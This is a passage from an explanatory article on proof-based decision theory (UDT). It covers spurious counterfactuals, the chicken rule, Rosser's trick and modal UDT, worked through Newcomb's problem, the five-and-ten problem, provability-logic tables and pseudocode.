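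A *satisficer* avoids this problem because it takes an action once it has proved that the action reaches a fixed target, such as a payoff of at least $7. It relies only on a claim about the action it then takes, so the if-part comes true and the payoff is at least $7. In the five-and-ten problem, this satisficer takes the $10. But the proof guarantees only that the payoff meets the target, so with a target of $4 it might take the $5. With a target of $11, it would find no action to take. An agent that wants the better of two options has to rely on a claim about the option it will reject, and that claim can be worthless because its if-part is false.

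### A program that looks for bad advice

An agent could also receive its proofs from elsewhere and only check them. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev shows that such an agent can still make the wrong choice, even if it checks the proofs carefully.

The agent takes a proof P as its input. P must show that some action a leads to a payoff u and that any other action leads to at most u, which is a stricter standard than a single payoff claim. Deceiving the agent is difficult because P has to be about A(P), what the agent does on receiving P, and a proof can never be long enough to contain a statement that quotes the whole proof. In the discussion under *Decision Theories* (2012), a commenter had doubted for this reason that such a deception was possible, because the more the agent reads, the longer the proof has to be.

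Slepnev gets around this with a program, Q(), that produces the proof. A short program can stand in for a long proof, so the claims can be about A(Q()). In the example, action 1 pays $5 and anything else pays $10:

```
def U():
    return 5 if A(Q()) == 1 else 10

def A(P):
    check whether P proves, for some a and u, that
       "A(Q())=a → U()=u, and A(Q())≠a → U()≤u"
    if it does, return that a
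    otherwise decide by other means

def Q():
    go through all proofs until one of them proves X
    return that proof
```

X is the sentence "A(Q())=1 → U()=5, and A(Q())≠1 → U()≤5", meaning that action 1 pays $5 and no other action pays more. Q() and X each contain a description of the other, through the same quining technique that gives an agent access to its own code.

1. Suppose X has a proof. Q() eventually finds it and passes it to the agent.
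2. The agent checks the proof, finds it valid and returns 1, so U() returns 5.
3. The first half of X is now true because U() returned 5. The second half is true because its if-part, A(Q())≠1, is false.
4. So if X has a proof, X is true. PA can carry out steps 1 to 3, so it proves □X → X.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.

Q() therefore finds its proof, the agent checks it correctly and accepts it, and the payoff is $5 when $10 was available. Vladimir_Nesov (2012) notes in *Consequentialist Formal Systems* that an enemy who supplies formally correct proofs can persuade such an agent to take any action, whatever the agent prefers, just by changing the target sentence Q() looks for. This does not make PA inconsistent, because each target gives a different program Q(), so the proofs are about different computations.

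*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) treats spurious proofs as a weakness that an adversary could exploit, but points out that an agent may also find such a proof by itself. Slepnev's long calculation, described in the previous section, makes this possible. If it sits in the branch of U() that returns 10, it lengthens the honest proof but leaves the spurious proof for action 1 about as short as before. In a made-up example, the honest proof has 1,000 symbols and the spurious one has 5,000. If the calculation adds 100,000 symbols to the honest proof, the spurious proof becomes about a twentieth as long as the honest one. A designer who tries to save time by having the agent start with the actions likely to have short proofs may then have built an agent that acts on spurious ones.

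Demski and Garrabrant similarly conclude that acting on the shortest proof does not protect an agent from spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem. When the world program is as simple as the one above, an agent that searches for proofs from shortest to longest takes the $10. But replacing that program with one that provably gives the same payoffs and is harder to predict makes the shortest proof a spurious one that bypasses the complications.

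Slepnev also considers a variant in which the branch with the long calculation returns 0 instead of 10. Action 1 is then the right choice, but the agent may choose it because of the spurious proof. Someone who tested the agent on this problem would see it earn the most money available and would have no reason to suspect its reasoning.

### True conditionals as advice

The agent that took the $5 relied on A()=10 → U()=0. As a material conditional, this sentence is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10. The agent mistakes it for a statement of what it would receive if it took the $10, which is $10, not $0. The proof is valid, and the error occurs when the agent uses the conditional to choose an action.

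Because of this gap, true statements can lead an agent to the wrong action. A comment on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* imagines an agent that asks a function for probabilities instead of searching for proofs. The agent would get 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. The function gives 99 percent probability to both "A()=1 → U()=1" and "A()=2 → U()=5". The agent calculates that action 1 is worth about 1 and action 2 about 5, so it takes action 2 and gets 5. Both statements are then true, the first because the agent did not take action 1. The commenter had once considered grading such functions by how much probability they give to false statements. This function would get an excellent grade, even though the agent that relied on it got 995 less than it could have.

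Someone replied that the adviser can be "100% truthful and evil at the same time", because making true statements is not the same as making provable ones. Accepting only provable statements, as this distinction suggests, is not enough, because every statement Slepnev's Q() provides comes with a proof. Provability alone also cannot separate good claims from bad ones, because PA proves every claim about what the unchosen action pays.

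The proof of the useful claim A()=10 → U()=10 uses only the code of U(), like the sensible proofs in Newcomb's problem. The proof of A()=10 → U()=0 depends on the agent not taking the $10, so that claim would become false if a program that always returns 10 replaced the agent.

Forbidding the agent to use any proof of what it will do does not solve the problem. *Decision Theories* explains that a harmless-looking statement about numbers may encode the same fact, and no program can recognise every such encoding. The post also considers an agent that derives only how the other player responds to each action and then looks up the payoffs in a table it has been given. This agent can still go wrong in Newcomb's problem. Once PA proves that it does not one-box, PA also proves "if I one-box, the predictor forecasts two-boxing", and the table gives $0 for one-boxing.

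A more direct repair, proposed in *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals*, is to have the agent consider what would happen if it were replaced by a program that simply takes the action in question. The paper motivates this with an informal example of the mistake, in which a professor imagines slashing the tyres of their own car. The professor reasons that they would only do so for a good reason, perhaps because they badly needed an excuse to miss an appointment. That may be a fair inference about the professor, but it is no reason to expect a good result from slashing the tyres now.

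Substitution works for the five-and-ten problem, but a commenter replied that it amounts to causal decision theory and might fail on the problems that proof-based agents were meant to solve. In Newcomb's problem, it would fail to account for a predictor that runs a differently written copy of the agent, just as replacing A() with a constant does. Benson-Tilsen accepts that considering other programs would give correct payoffs when the world responds only to the agent's output. The agent is made to reason about its own code so that it can recognise its copies by deduction.

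The agent that takes the $5 will not discover its mistake by thinking longer, since its proof is valid. It won't learn from experience either, because it never takes the $10 and so never sees what doing so pays. If it did take the $10, it would receive $10, and the theorem that taking it pays 0 would be false, which is impossible if PA is sound. An agent can use this contradiction to protect itself by committing to take any action that PA proves it will not take.

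## A rule that takes any action proved impossible

Suppose an agent takes any action that PA proves it will not take. Such a proof would make its own conclusion false, and PA is sound, so no such proof exists. The principle of explosion therefore can't produce worthless claims about what an action pays.

Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, builds this response into an agent with a provability oracle. Slepnev developed the idea with Vladimir Nesov, who had put the rule into words that April: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". It is now called the *chicken rule*, or "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. In Newcomb's problem, the agent looks like this:

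```
def A():
    for a in [1, 2]:
        if PA proves "A()≠a":
            return a                 # the chicken rule
    for a in [1, 2]:
        find a u such that PA proves "A()=a → U()=u"
        if there is none, give up
    return the action with the highest u
```

The oracle reports only whether a search through the proofs of PA, made without the oracle, would ever find a given sentence, not what A() will do. One commenter suspected a paradox, because a program with an oracle could use it to look up its own action and then do the opposite. If A() did the opposite of what PA had proved, the oracle's answer would still be correct, and PA would have proved something false.

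### The proof that the agent one-boxes

The proof has two lemmas and uses the same world program as before. Here, "PA refutes an action" means that PA proves the agent does not take it.

*Lemma 1: PA proves that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and that two-boxing pays $1,000.* Both proofs use only the code of U(), as they did for Slepnev's earlier agent.

*Lemma 2: PA proves no other payoff for either action.* Suppose PA also proved that one-boxing pays $42. U() has only one output, so this claim and Lemma 1 together imply A()≠1. The agent would find that PA refutes one-boxing and return 1, so PA would have proved something false. If PA proved a different payoff for two-boxing, the agent would likewise take an action that PA refutes. Since PA is sound, it proves neither claim.

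PA therefore does not prove either action impossible, so the chicken rule never takes effect. The agent finds that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking two yields $1,000, so it takes one box.

The rule also blocks the argument that led an agent to take the $5 instead of the $10. That argument needed PA to show that the agent would respond to a proof of A()=5 by taking the $5. But such a proof would also show that the agent doesn't take the $10, so under the rule the agent would take the $10.

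Slepnev's earlier agent needed a limit on proof length, and nothing in the world program determines how high to set it. The new agent has no such limit. If PA proves a payoff for every action, the agent takes the action that PA proves to be best.

The rule also gives each option a consistent description. PA does not refute two-boxing, so adding A()=2 to PA as an axiom creates no contradiction, even though the agent one-boxes. Nesov pointed out that one could get the same effect by replacing the agent with an equivalent program that PA cannot analyse. But that would require finding every copy of the agent in the world program, which is the problem proof search was meant to solve.

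A commenter suggested a milder rule, under which the agent ignores any action that PA refutes and picks the best of the rest. Nesov called this fatalist, because the agent would be asking what it is going to do instead of what it should do. A worse problem is that the rule leaves the agent with no actions to choose from. For each action, PA can prove from the agent's code that if PA refutes the action, the agent does not take it. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore refutes every action.

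### Why the theory must be sound

Slepnev originally wrote in the post that a rival claim would make the theory inconsistent, then changed "inconsistent" to "unsound" after commenters objected. Whether the theory would be inconsistent or merely unsound depends on the order in which the agent checks its actions.

The agent first checks whether PA refutes one-boxing. If it did, PA could verify that proof and so also prove that the agent returns 1, contradicting itself. If PA refuted only two-boxing, the agent would return 2, because there is a proof of A()≠2 and no proof of A()≠1. But PA cannot prove that A()≠1 has no proof, because it never proves that of any sentence. PA would therefore have proved a false statement, A()≠2, without necessarily contradicting itself.

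This can happen with a theory that is consistent but unsound, such as PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". Suppose the agent uses this enlarged theory instead of PA.

1. The theory proves that it is itself inconsistent, and an inconsistent theory proves everything. It therefore proves that it refutes one-boxing.
2. From the agent's code, it concludes that the agent returns 1. It therefore refutes two-boxing.
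3. The theory is in fact consistent, so it does not also refute one-boxing.
4. The agent checks one-boxing and finds no refutation. It then checks two-boxing, finds one, and takes both boxes for $1,000.

A derivation in the comments on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* shows that the same thing happens with any consistent theory that proves its own inconsistency.

PA cannot prove Lemma 2, because the lemma states that certain sentences have no proof in PA. It also cannot prove that the agent one-boxes. If it could, it would also prove that the agent does not two-box, and the rule would then make the agent take both boxes.

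One commenter concluded that any theory in which the argument for one-boxing can be carried out must be unsound. The reply was that the argument involves two theories. The agent searches for proofs in PA, while people who check the lemmas rely on a stronger theory, such as standard set theory, which can prove that PA is sound. The agent could search for proofs in set theory instead, but the lemmas would then depend on set theory being sound.

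### How the search order determines the choice

Benson-Tilsen also studied what happens without the chicken rule. For each action, the agent from the five-and-ten problem goes through a list of possible payoffs and records the first one for which the oracle finds a proof. Its choice depends only on the true payoff and the first listed payoff for each action.

This is because the agent always records one of these two numbers. The oracle accepts the true payoff because PA can prove it from the world program. If the oracle also accepts a false payoff, the two claims together imply that the agent does not take the action, so PA proves every claim about that action's payoff. In that case, the oracle has already accepted the first payoff on the list.

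To predict the choice, Benson-Tilsen defines two terms. Ties go to the action with the higher number, which is two-boxing here.

- Action X *dominates* action Y if X's true payoff and X's first-searched payoff both beat Y's first-searched payoff. (This is different from the dominance in the causal argument for two-boxing.)
- An action is *safe* if it dominates every action with a higher true payoff and no action with a lower true payoff dominates it.

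By the theorem, exactly one action is safe, and the agent takes it. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing has the higher true payoff, so the agent one-boxes unless two-boxing dominates one-boxing.

| First searched for one-boxing | First searched for two-boxing | Does two-boxing dominate? | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000 | Yes, $1,000 beats $0 both times | Two boxes |
| $0 | $0 | Yes, $1,000 beats $0, and two-boxing wins the tie | Two boxes |
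| $1,000 | $0 | No, $0 does not beat $1,000 | One box |
| $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 | No, $1,000 does not beat $1,001,000 | One box |

A programmer gets the second row by listing the payoffs from lowest to highest for both actions and breaking ties in favor of two-boxing.

Domination requires two comparisons because PA may be unable to prove which payoff the agent would record for two-boxing. Suppose PA refuted one-boxing. The agent would then record the first-searched payoff for one-boxing, and either the first-searched or the true payoff for two-boxing. If both possible two-boxing payoffs exceed the payoff recorded for one-boxing, PA can prove that the agent would take both boxes in either case. PA then proves that if it refutes one-boxing, the agent does not one-box, so by Löb's theorem PA does refute one-boxing.

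The third row shows why the agent does not two-box when domination fails. Suppose it did.

1. PA is sound, so the agent has recorded the true payoff, $1,000, for two-boxing.
2. The agent preferred this to one-boxing, so it must have recorded the false payoff of $1,000 for one-boxing and broken the tie in favour of two-boxing.
3. PA can verify the false record. It can also prove that, if it refuted two-boxing, the agent would record $0 for that action and would one-box.
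4. By Löb's theorem, PA refutes two-boxing. But the agent two-boxes, so PA has proved something false, which is impossible.

With more than two actions, one can find the safe action by going through them once and comparing each with the winner so far.

### Searching for the best payoff first

In the last row of the table, both lists start with the highest payoff in Newcomb's original problem. This has the same effect as the chicken rule. Benson-Tilsen makes the connection explicit by putting the symbol ∞, which beats every number, at the front of each list. The world never pays ∞, so PA can prove that an action pays ∞ only if PA also refutes that action. The first question on each list is therefore the same as the question in the chicken rule. If the oracle answered yes, the agent would take an action that PA refutes. Because PA is sound, the oracle always answers no, and the agent goes on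 to record the true payoffs.

Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that tries payoffs from best to worst and acts on the first proof it finds. This agent has no separate chicken rule but gets the same protection. If PA refuted some action, PA would also prove that this action leads to the best payoff on the list. The agent would then take an action for which PA proves the best payoff, and since PA is sound, the agent would receive that payoff. If PA refutes no action, there are no spurious conditionals to find.

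Spurious conditionals can still exist for this agent, but they do no harm. Suppose its list for Newcomb's problem starts at $1,000,000 and it checks one-boxing first. It immediately finds a proof that one-boxing pays $1,000,000, so it one-boxes. These steps can be checked in PA, so PA proves that the agent doesn't two-box, and therefore that two-boxing pays a billion dollars, but by then the agent has already one-boxed.

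The protection covers only the agent's own options, as with Slepnev's earlier agent. Soares and Fallenstein show that if a program always takes the worst of three actions, the search can recommend the second-best one to it, because PA proves that the program does not take that action.

Benson-Tilsen concludes that playing chicken is "the only way to win". The argument concerns a programmer who knows the possible actions and payoffs, but not which action pays what, and who must choose the search order in advance. Suppose the action with the lowest first-searched payoff, after the tie-break, has $5 first on its list. If another action truly pays $6, it dominates the first action, so the agent would never take the first action, even if it paid a billion dollars. To guarantee the best choice whatever the true payoffs are, the programmer must start every list with the highest possible payoff or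 with ∞.

This argument assumes that the first action could pay more than the action that dominates it. When there is a highest payoff, other search orders can also be safe. Suppose the only possible payoffs are $0 and $10. The agent searches for $10 first when considering action 1 and for $0 first when considering action 2, and it breaks ties in favor of action 2. Action 1 then dominates action 2 only if action 1 truly pays $10, which is the most any action can pay.

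The result covers only agents that have an oracle, have finitely many actions, and choose solely by proving what payoffs their own actions lead to. Their search order must be simple enough for PA to reason about, and the payoff must depend only on the action taken. Slepnev's first agent, which searches all proofs up to a length limit, is outside this class and can one-box without an explicit chicken rule.

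### Objections to the rule

Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unappealing because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. Nobody can give this agent a correct prediction of its choice as an axiom. For example, if someone adds "A() returns 1" to the agent's theory as an axiom, the theory proves that the agent does not take both boxes. The agent then takes both boxes, receives $1,000 and makes the axiom false.

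Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, replies that the rule blocks only unconditional predictions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs, neither player can prove that it will cooperate, but each can prove that if it cooperates, the other does too. The agent needs only the conditional claim to choose. In the comments, Nesov suggests that controlling an event may mean being unable to predict it outright but able to predict it given each of one's own actions.

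Benson-Tilsen also asks whether the agent would delete the rule if it could edit its own code. If PA is sound, the rule never takes effect, so it does no harm. But PA cannot prove this, so as far as the agent can prove, the rule might one day make it take a terrible action.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies the more general question of whether agents keep their own properties over time, under the name "tiling". Löb's theorem had been a serious obstacle to tiling results for agents that must prove that their actions meet some standard. The paper sketches positive results for agents that maximise expected utility instead. These results leave open whether a proof-based agent would keep the chicken rule.

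*Two issues with playing chicken with the universe* calls the rule a hack and tries to get around it. Its example is an agent that always pictures the number it is about to choose, and no other. One might prove from a scan of the agent's brain that it will picture 5, without first proving that it will choose 5. If it chose 10, it would picture 10, which contradicts the proof that it will picture 5. One could derive any payoff for choosing 10 from that contradiction, apparently without ever proving what the agent will choose.

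This does not get around the rule for an agent with an oracle. If choosing 10 contradicts what PA has proved about the picture, PA also proves that the agent does not choose 10. The oracle reports this, so under the rule the agent chooses 10. An agent that can check only proofs up to a certain length might miss that proof, because it takes a few more lines to derive.

The post's broader complaint is harder to answer, because the chicken rule prevents one kind of contradiction without explaining what "if I had chosen otherwise" should mean. Some payoff claims that PA proves about an agent that follows the rule still look wrong.

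### Doing without an oracle

A definition of the best choice can rely on an oracle, but an agent that needs one cannot be run. A program without an oracle can still follow a limited version of the rule.

In Nesov's version, the agent first checks every proof up to a certain length and takes any action that one of them refutes. The difficulty is choosing that length. Suppose the sensible payoff proofs and a rival proof each have at most L symbols. Combining a sensible proof with the rival one refutes the action in a little over 2L symbols. If L is 1,000 and the combination takes another 100 symbols, checking all proofs of up to 2,100 symbols is enough to find the refutation. The agent would then take the refuted action, and PA could prove this by going through the run, which is finite and uses no oracle. PA would contradict itself, so if PA is consistent, no rival proof has 1,000 symbols or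 fewer.

The programmer has to know L in advance. A commenter objected that extending the check changes the agent's code, which might make proofs about the agent longer and so increase L. Nesov accepted that this could happen. It doesn't happen in Newcomb's problem, because the sensible proofs never use the agent's code. In other problems, the programmer needs an upper bound on L that still holds after the check is extended.

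Another version avoids choosing a length in advance by using *Rosser's trick*, named after the logician J. Barkley Rosser, who strengthened Gödel's incompleteness theorem in 1936 by comparing which of two proofs comes first. For each action a, the agent goes through proofs from shortest to longest:

```
def A():
    for a in [1, 2]:
        for n = 1, 2, 3, ...:
            for each proof of length n:
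                if it proves "A()≠a": return a
                if it proves "A()=a → U()=u": record u for a
            if there is a record for a, go on to the next action
    return the action with the highest recorded u
```

The agent always halts if PA proves some payoff for each action. Suppose the shortest proof of any payoff claim about two-boxing has n symbols. If PA is consistent, it has no proof of A()≠2 with n symbols or fewer. Otherwise the agent would find that proof before moving on and return 2, and PA could then prove both A()=2 and A()≠2.

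A proof that uses the principle of explosion contains a refutation of the action, so it must be longer than n symbols. The agent therefore never records a payoff from such a proof. Unlike the version with an oracle, this one requires PA to be consistent but not necessarily sound.

The guarantee is weaker than Lemma 2. Suppose a rival claim has a proof of 1,000 symbols that does not rely on refuting the action, while the sensible proof has 3,000 symbols. The agent would stop at 1,000 symbols and record the rival payoff. Combining the two proofs refutes the action, but takes more than 4,000 symbols, so the agent never reaches that refutation. Continuing the search for another 100 symbols after finding a payoff would find somewhat longer refutations, but not this one. To rule out every rival that is shorter than the sensible proof, the agent must search far enough to reach the combined proof,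 as in Nesov's version.

### Payoffs that are real numbers

The last step of Slepnev's algorithm compares payoffs, which is easy for whole numbers and fractions. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* (2012), whose title uses Slepnev's username, points out that this step can fail for real numbers. Real numbers have no standard written form, so PA might prove a payoff for each action without proving which is higher. The order of the two payoffs might even depend on what A() returns, and an oracle does not solve this problem in general.

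The proposed repair is to search for lower bounds instead of exact payoffs. The agent spends a fixed time looking for proofs that an action pays at least u, where u is a fraction, and then takes the action with the highest proven bound. If one action pays π dollars and the other pays $3.14, a proof that the first pays at least $3.141 is enough for the agent to choose it, as long as the agent finds no higher bound for the other.

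This agent has no oracle and no chicken rule, but it one-boxes in Newcomb's problem if it has enough time. As with Slepnev's first agent, this is because any bound it acts on must be true, and two-boxing pays only $1,000.

A commenter worried that time might run out before the bounds were precise enough. The suggested alternative was to prove both a lower and an upper bound for each action, and to act once the two ranges no longer overlap. But this could bring back the original problem. If PA quickly refuted one-boxing, the agent could prove that one-boxing pays exactly $0 and two-boxing pays exactly $1,000, and it would take both boxes. Adding the chicken rule prevents this. The agent that uses only lower bounds does not need the rule, because refuting an action lets it prove ever higher lower bounds for that action, making it more attractive.

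## Computing the agent's choice with provability logic

So far, determining what each agent with a provability oracle does has required a separate proof, with lemmas about which sentences PA can and cannot prove. For a large class of agents and problems, filling in a short table gives the answer instead. The method comes from *provability logic*, which leaves out most of arithmetic and deals only with which sentences have proofs.

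In *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, Slepnev (posting as cousin_it, 2017) used provability logic to rewrite the agent that has an oracle. People now call the result *modal UDT* because provability logic is a *modal* logic, one that adds operators such as "necessarily" to ordinary logic.

### From programs to formulas

The standard system of provability logic is GL, short for Gödel and Löb. A formula of GL can contain variables that stand for whole sentences, the connectives "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", and the provability box. It cannot refer to particular numbers or programs. GL adds to ordinary logic the three rules for the box from the first section and the version of Löb's theorem that PA itself proves, □(□φ → φ) → □φ.

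In 1976 the logician Robert Solovay showed that GL needs no further axioms or rules, because it already proves a formula exactly when PA proves every sentence that results from replacing the formula's variables with sentences of arithmetic. GL is also much easier to handle than PA, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A program can always determine whether GL proves a given formula, but no program can determine whether PA proves any given sentence of arithmetic.

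Fallenstein's tutorial *From halting oracles to modal logic* shows how to translate programs into formulas. In its example, the world program pays 10 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that action 1 leads to a payoff of 10, and otherwise ends up taking action 2. Let a stand for "the agent takes action 1" and u for "the payoff is 10". The code of the two programs then gives two equivalences, where ↔ means "if and only if":

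- a ↔ □(a → u), from the agent
- u ↔ a, from the world program

Replacing u with a in the agent's formula gives a ↔ □(a → a). PA proves a → a, so a is true and the agent takes action 1.

The formula for a is circular, because it defines the agent's action by what PA proves about that same action. A circular definition may have no solution, as with a ↔ ¬a, or be satisfied by every sentence, as with a ↔ a. A formula is *modalized* in a if every a in it is inside a box, and *fully modalized* if the same is true of all its variables. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved the *fixed-point theorem* in 1975. It guarantees that if the right-hand side is modalized in a, there is a solution that does not contain a, and all solutions are provably equivalent. For example, the solution of a ↔ ¬□a is ¬□⊥, the sentence "PA is consistent".

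Only the agent's formulas have to be fully modalized. An agent with an oracle can't run the world program, so its code refers to the payoff only in questions about what PA proves. The world program can run the agent, so in u ↔ a the action appears outside any box. Substituting the world program's formula into the agent's puts everything on the right-hand side inside a box, so the theorem applies. The solution depends only on the formulas, so it doesn't matter how the code is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* uses this to show that differently written programs can cooperate.

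With more actions and payoffs, the formulas soon become long. The tutorial's general method is to list every combination of answers the oracle might give, run the agent's code on each, and join the combinations that lead to a given action. Newcomb's original table has two actions and four payoffs, so the agent may ask eight questions, which have 256 combinations of answers. But one can find the solution without writing out the formula.

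### A line of numbered worlds

Once the agent's and the world program's formulas refer only to each other, one can evaluate them on a line of *worlds* numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. These worlds are positions at which a formula is true or false, and are unrelated to the world program. "And", "or" and "not" work as usual at each world, and □φ holds at a world if φ holds at every lower-numbered world.

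| Formula | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ | True | False | False | False |
| □□⊥ | True | True | False | False |
| ¬□⊥ | False | True | True | True |
| ¬□(¬□⊥) | False | True | True | True |

World 0 has no worlds below it, so every formula that begins with a box holds there, even □⊥, which means "PA proves that 0 = 1". At world 1, □⊥ is false because ⊥ is false at world 0.

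A sentence without variables is provable in PA if it holds at every world, and true if it holds from some world on. The sentence ¬□⊥ fails at world 0 and holds at every other world, so it is true but not provable, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem for PA. The last two rows are identical, which confirms that ¬□⊥ solves a ↔ ¬□a.

The low-numbered worlds represent defects that PA cannot prove it lacks. At world 0, PA is inconsistent. At world 1, PA is consistent but proves that it is inconsistent. At world 2, PA does not prove that it is inconsistent but proves that it proves this, and the pattern continues at later worlds. A provable sentence must hold at every one of these worlds. PA is in fact sound and has none of these defects, so a sentence's actual truth value is the one it settles on as the world numbers increase.

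Every sentence without variables eventually settles on one truth value along the line, because it is equivalent to some combination of ⊥, □⊥, □□⊥ and so on, each of which changes from true to false at most once. Boolos (2010) describes this in *On GL* as one of the oldest results in provability logic.

A box depends only on lower-numbered worlds, so one can solve a circular definition by starting at world 0 and working upwards. The simplest agent cousin_it considers makes one yes-or-no choice, a, and wants some sentence o to be true. It chooses yes exactly when PA proves that choosing yes implies o, so a ↔ □(a → o). The table gives its choice for four kinds of o.

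| What o is | Choice at world 0 | Choice from world 1 on | Is o true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always true | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Always false | Yes | No | No |
| "The agent chooses yes" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The agent chooses no" | Yes | No | Yes |

In the last row, the agent chooses yes at world 0 because the box holds there automatically, and this choice makes o false. World 0 is therefore a counterexample to "yes leads to o". It is accessible from every later world, so the agent chooses no at all of them and o is true. The agent gets what it wants in every case except the one where o is false whatever it does.

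Formulas that still contain variables must be checked on branching trees of worlds instead of a single line. This takes more work, but the memory needed grows only polynomially with the length of the formula. *Mechanising Gödel–Löb Provability Logic*, which implements GL in the proof assistant HOL Light, says that a procedure based on constructing counterexamples would be far from optimal. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* studies matches between agents, and two of its authors wrote a program that computes the outcomes.

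### Newcomb's problem as a table

Modal UDT searches for the best payoff first, like the agent by Soares and Fallenstein in the previous section:

```
def A():
    for u in payoffs, from best to worst:
        for a in actions, in a fixed order:
            if PA proves "A()=a → U()=u":
                return a
    return DEFAULT
```

We find the agent's choice at a given world by going through these questions in order and stopping at the first one whose claim holds at all lower-numbered worlds. A claim such as "one-boxing pays $1,001,000" fails at a world only if the agent one-boxes there and gets some other amount, so it holds wherever the agent two-boxes.

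Suppose the programmer lists all four payoffs from Newcomb's original table and has the agent try one-boxing before two-boxing. The world program still pays $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for two.

| World | First claim that holds at all lower worlds | Choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One-boxing pays $1,001,000 | One box | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | Two-boxing pays $1,001,000 | Two boxes | $1,000 |
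| 2 | One-boxing pays $1,000,000 | One box | $1,000,000 |
| 3 and above | One-boxing pays $1,000,000 | One box | $1,000,000 |

At world 0, there is nothing to contradict the first claim on the list, so the agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000.

At world 1, the payoff at world 0 contradicts "one-boxing pays $1,001,000". The agent didn't two-box at world 0, so nothing contradicts "two-boxing pays $1,001,000", and the agent takes both boxes.

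At world 2, both claims about $1,001,000 have failed. The next claim on the list, "one-boxing pays $1,000,000", is true at world 0 and automatically true at world 1, so the agent one-boxes again. This adds no new combination of action and payoff, so the agent's choice never changes after that.

The agent therefore takes one box and gets the million, but PA cannot prove this, because the agent two-boxes at world 1. The table also shows that PA proves only two payoff claims, "one-boxing pays $1,000,000" and "two-boxing pays $1,000". These hold at every world, and any other payoff claim fails at world 0 or world 1. Reaching the same result from the two lemmas in the previous section required a separate argument about soundness.

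Here too, asking about $1,001,000 first serves the same purpose as the chicken rule. At world 1, PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, like the unsound theory that made an agent with the chicken rule take both boxes.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* uses a series of increasingly strong theories to predict more. PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 is PA+1 with the extra axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. Each extra axiom removes one more world from the start of the line. PA+n proves a sentence if it holds at every world numbered n or higher. PA+1 still can't prove that the agent one-boxes, because world 1 remains, but PA+2 can.

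If the agent tries two-boxing first, it takes both boxes at world 0 and one box from world 1 on. The order of the actions affects what PA+1 can prove about the agent, but the agent still gets the million.

### Harmless spurious conditionals

Now suppose the programmer lists only the two payoffs that the world program can produce, $1,000,000 and $1,000, and again has the agent try one-boxing first. At world 0, the agent accepts "one-boxing pays $1,000,000" because nothing contradicts it. It takes one box and gets $1,000,000, so the claim also holds at every later world and the agent always one-boxes.

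The formulas give the same answer. Let a stand for "the agent one-boxes" and u for "the payoff is $1,000,000". With one-boxing as the default, the agent's formula is

a ↔ □(a → u) or [¬□(¬a → u) and (□(a → ¬u) or ¬□(¬a → ¬u))].

The part before the first "or" is the agent's first question, and the rest covers what happens if the answer is no. In this world program, u ↔ a, so the first question becomes □(a → a). The answer is yes, so the rest makes no difference.

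Here PA proves that the agent one-boxes, so it also proves spurious conditionals about two-boxing. As in the previous section, these are harmless because the agent has already one-boxed.

The post by cousin_it originally stated that the design made spurious conditionals unprovable. A commenter gave a counterexample with payoffs of 5 and 10, in which the agent tries the better action first, and concluded that the agent either gets the highest possible payoff or finds no spurious conditionals. The post now claims only that spurious conditionals never lead to a worse outcome.

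The table method also reveals malignant cases. The agent that took the $5 in the five-and-ten problem first checked for a payoff of 5 from the $5 note and a payoff of 0 from the $10 note. At world 0 it records those two numbers and takes the $5. At world 1 it records the same numbers, because at world 0 the $5 note paid 5 and the agent didn't take the $10. The same happens at every later world, so PA proves that the agent takes the $5. The earlier derivation of this result needed eight lines and an explicit use of Löb's theorem.

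### Problems that need a stronger theory

Searching for the best payoff first does not always lead an agent to the best option. Suppose option 1 pays $1,000,000 if PA is consistent and $1,000 if it is not, while option 2 pays the reverse. PA is consistent, so option 1 is better. The table compares modal UDT using PA with modal UDT using PA+1, where both agents try option 1 first.

| World | Choice using PA | Payoff | Choice using PA+1 | Payoff |
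|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Option 1 | $1,000 | Option 1 | $1,000 |
| 1 | Option 2 | $1,000 | Option 1 | $1,000,000 |
| 2 | Option 1 | $1,000,000 | Option 1 | $1,000,000 |
| 3 and above | Option 2 | $1,000 | Option 1 | $1,000,000 |

The agent using PA cannot prove what option 1 pays, because it gets $1,000 from that option at world 0 and $1,000,000 at world 2. It can prove that option 2 pays $1,000, because it takes option 2 only at worlds where PA is consistent. It therefore chooses option 2, the only option whose payoff it can prove. The agent using PA+1 ignores world 0, so it can prove that option 1 pays $1,000,000.

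The *optimality result* for modal UDT states that a stronger theory always helps in this way if the problem is fair in the sense of being provably extensional. A decision problem is *extensional* if any two agents who take the same action get the same payoff, and *provably extensional* if GL proves this. Every problem whose formulas mention the agent's action only outside boxes is provably extensional, because ordinary logic is enough to prove it. Both Newcomb's problem and the choice between options 1 and 2 qualify.

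A problem may fail to be extensional if the payoff depends on what PA proves about the agent. For example, suppose a predictor fills box B only if PA proves that the agent one-boxes. A program that simply returns 1 would get the million, but an agent that one-boxes at every world except world 1 would get nothing, although it takes the same action.

For every provably extensional problem expressible in GL, there is a true sentence φ such that if modal UDT searches for proofs in PA with φ as an extra axiom, it gets the best payoff any agent can get on that problem. The proof has three steps.

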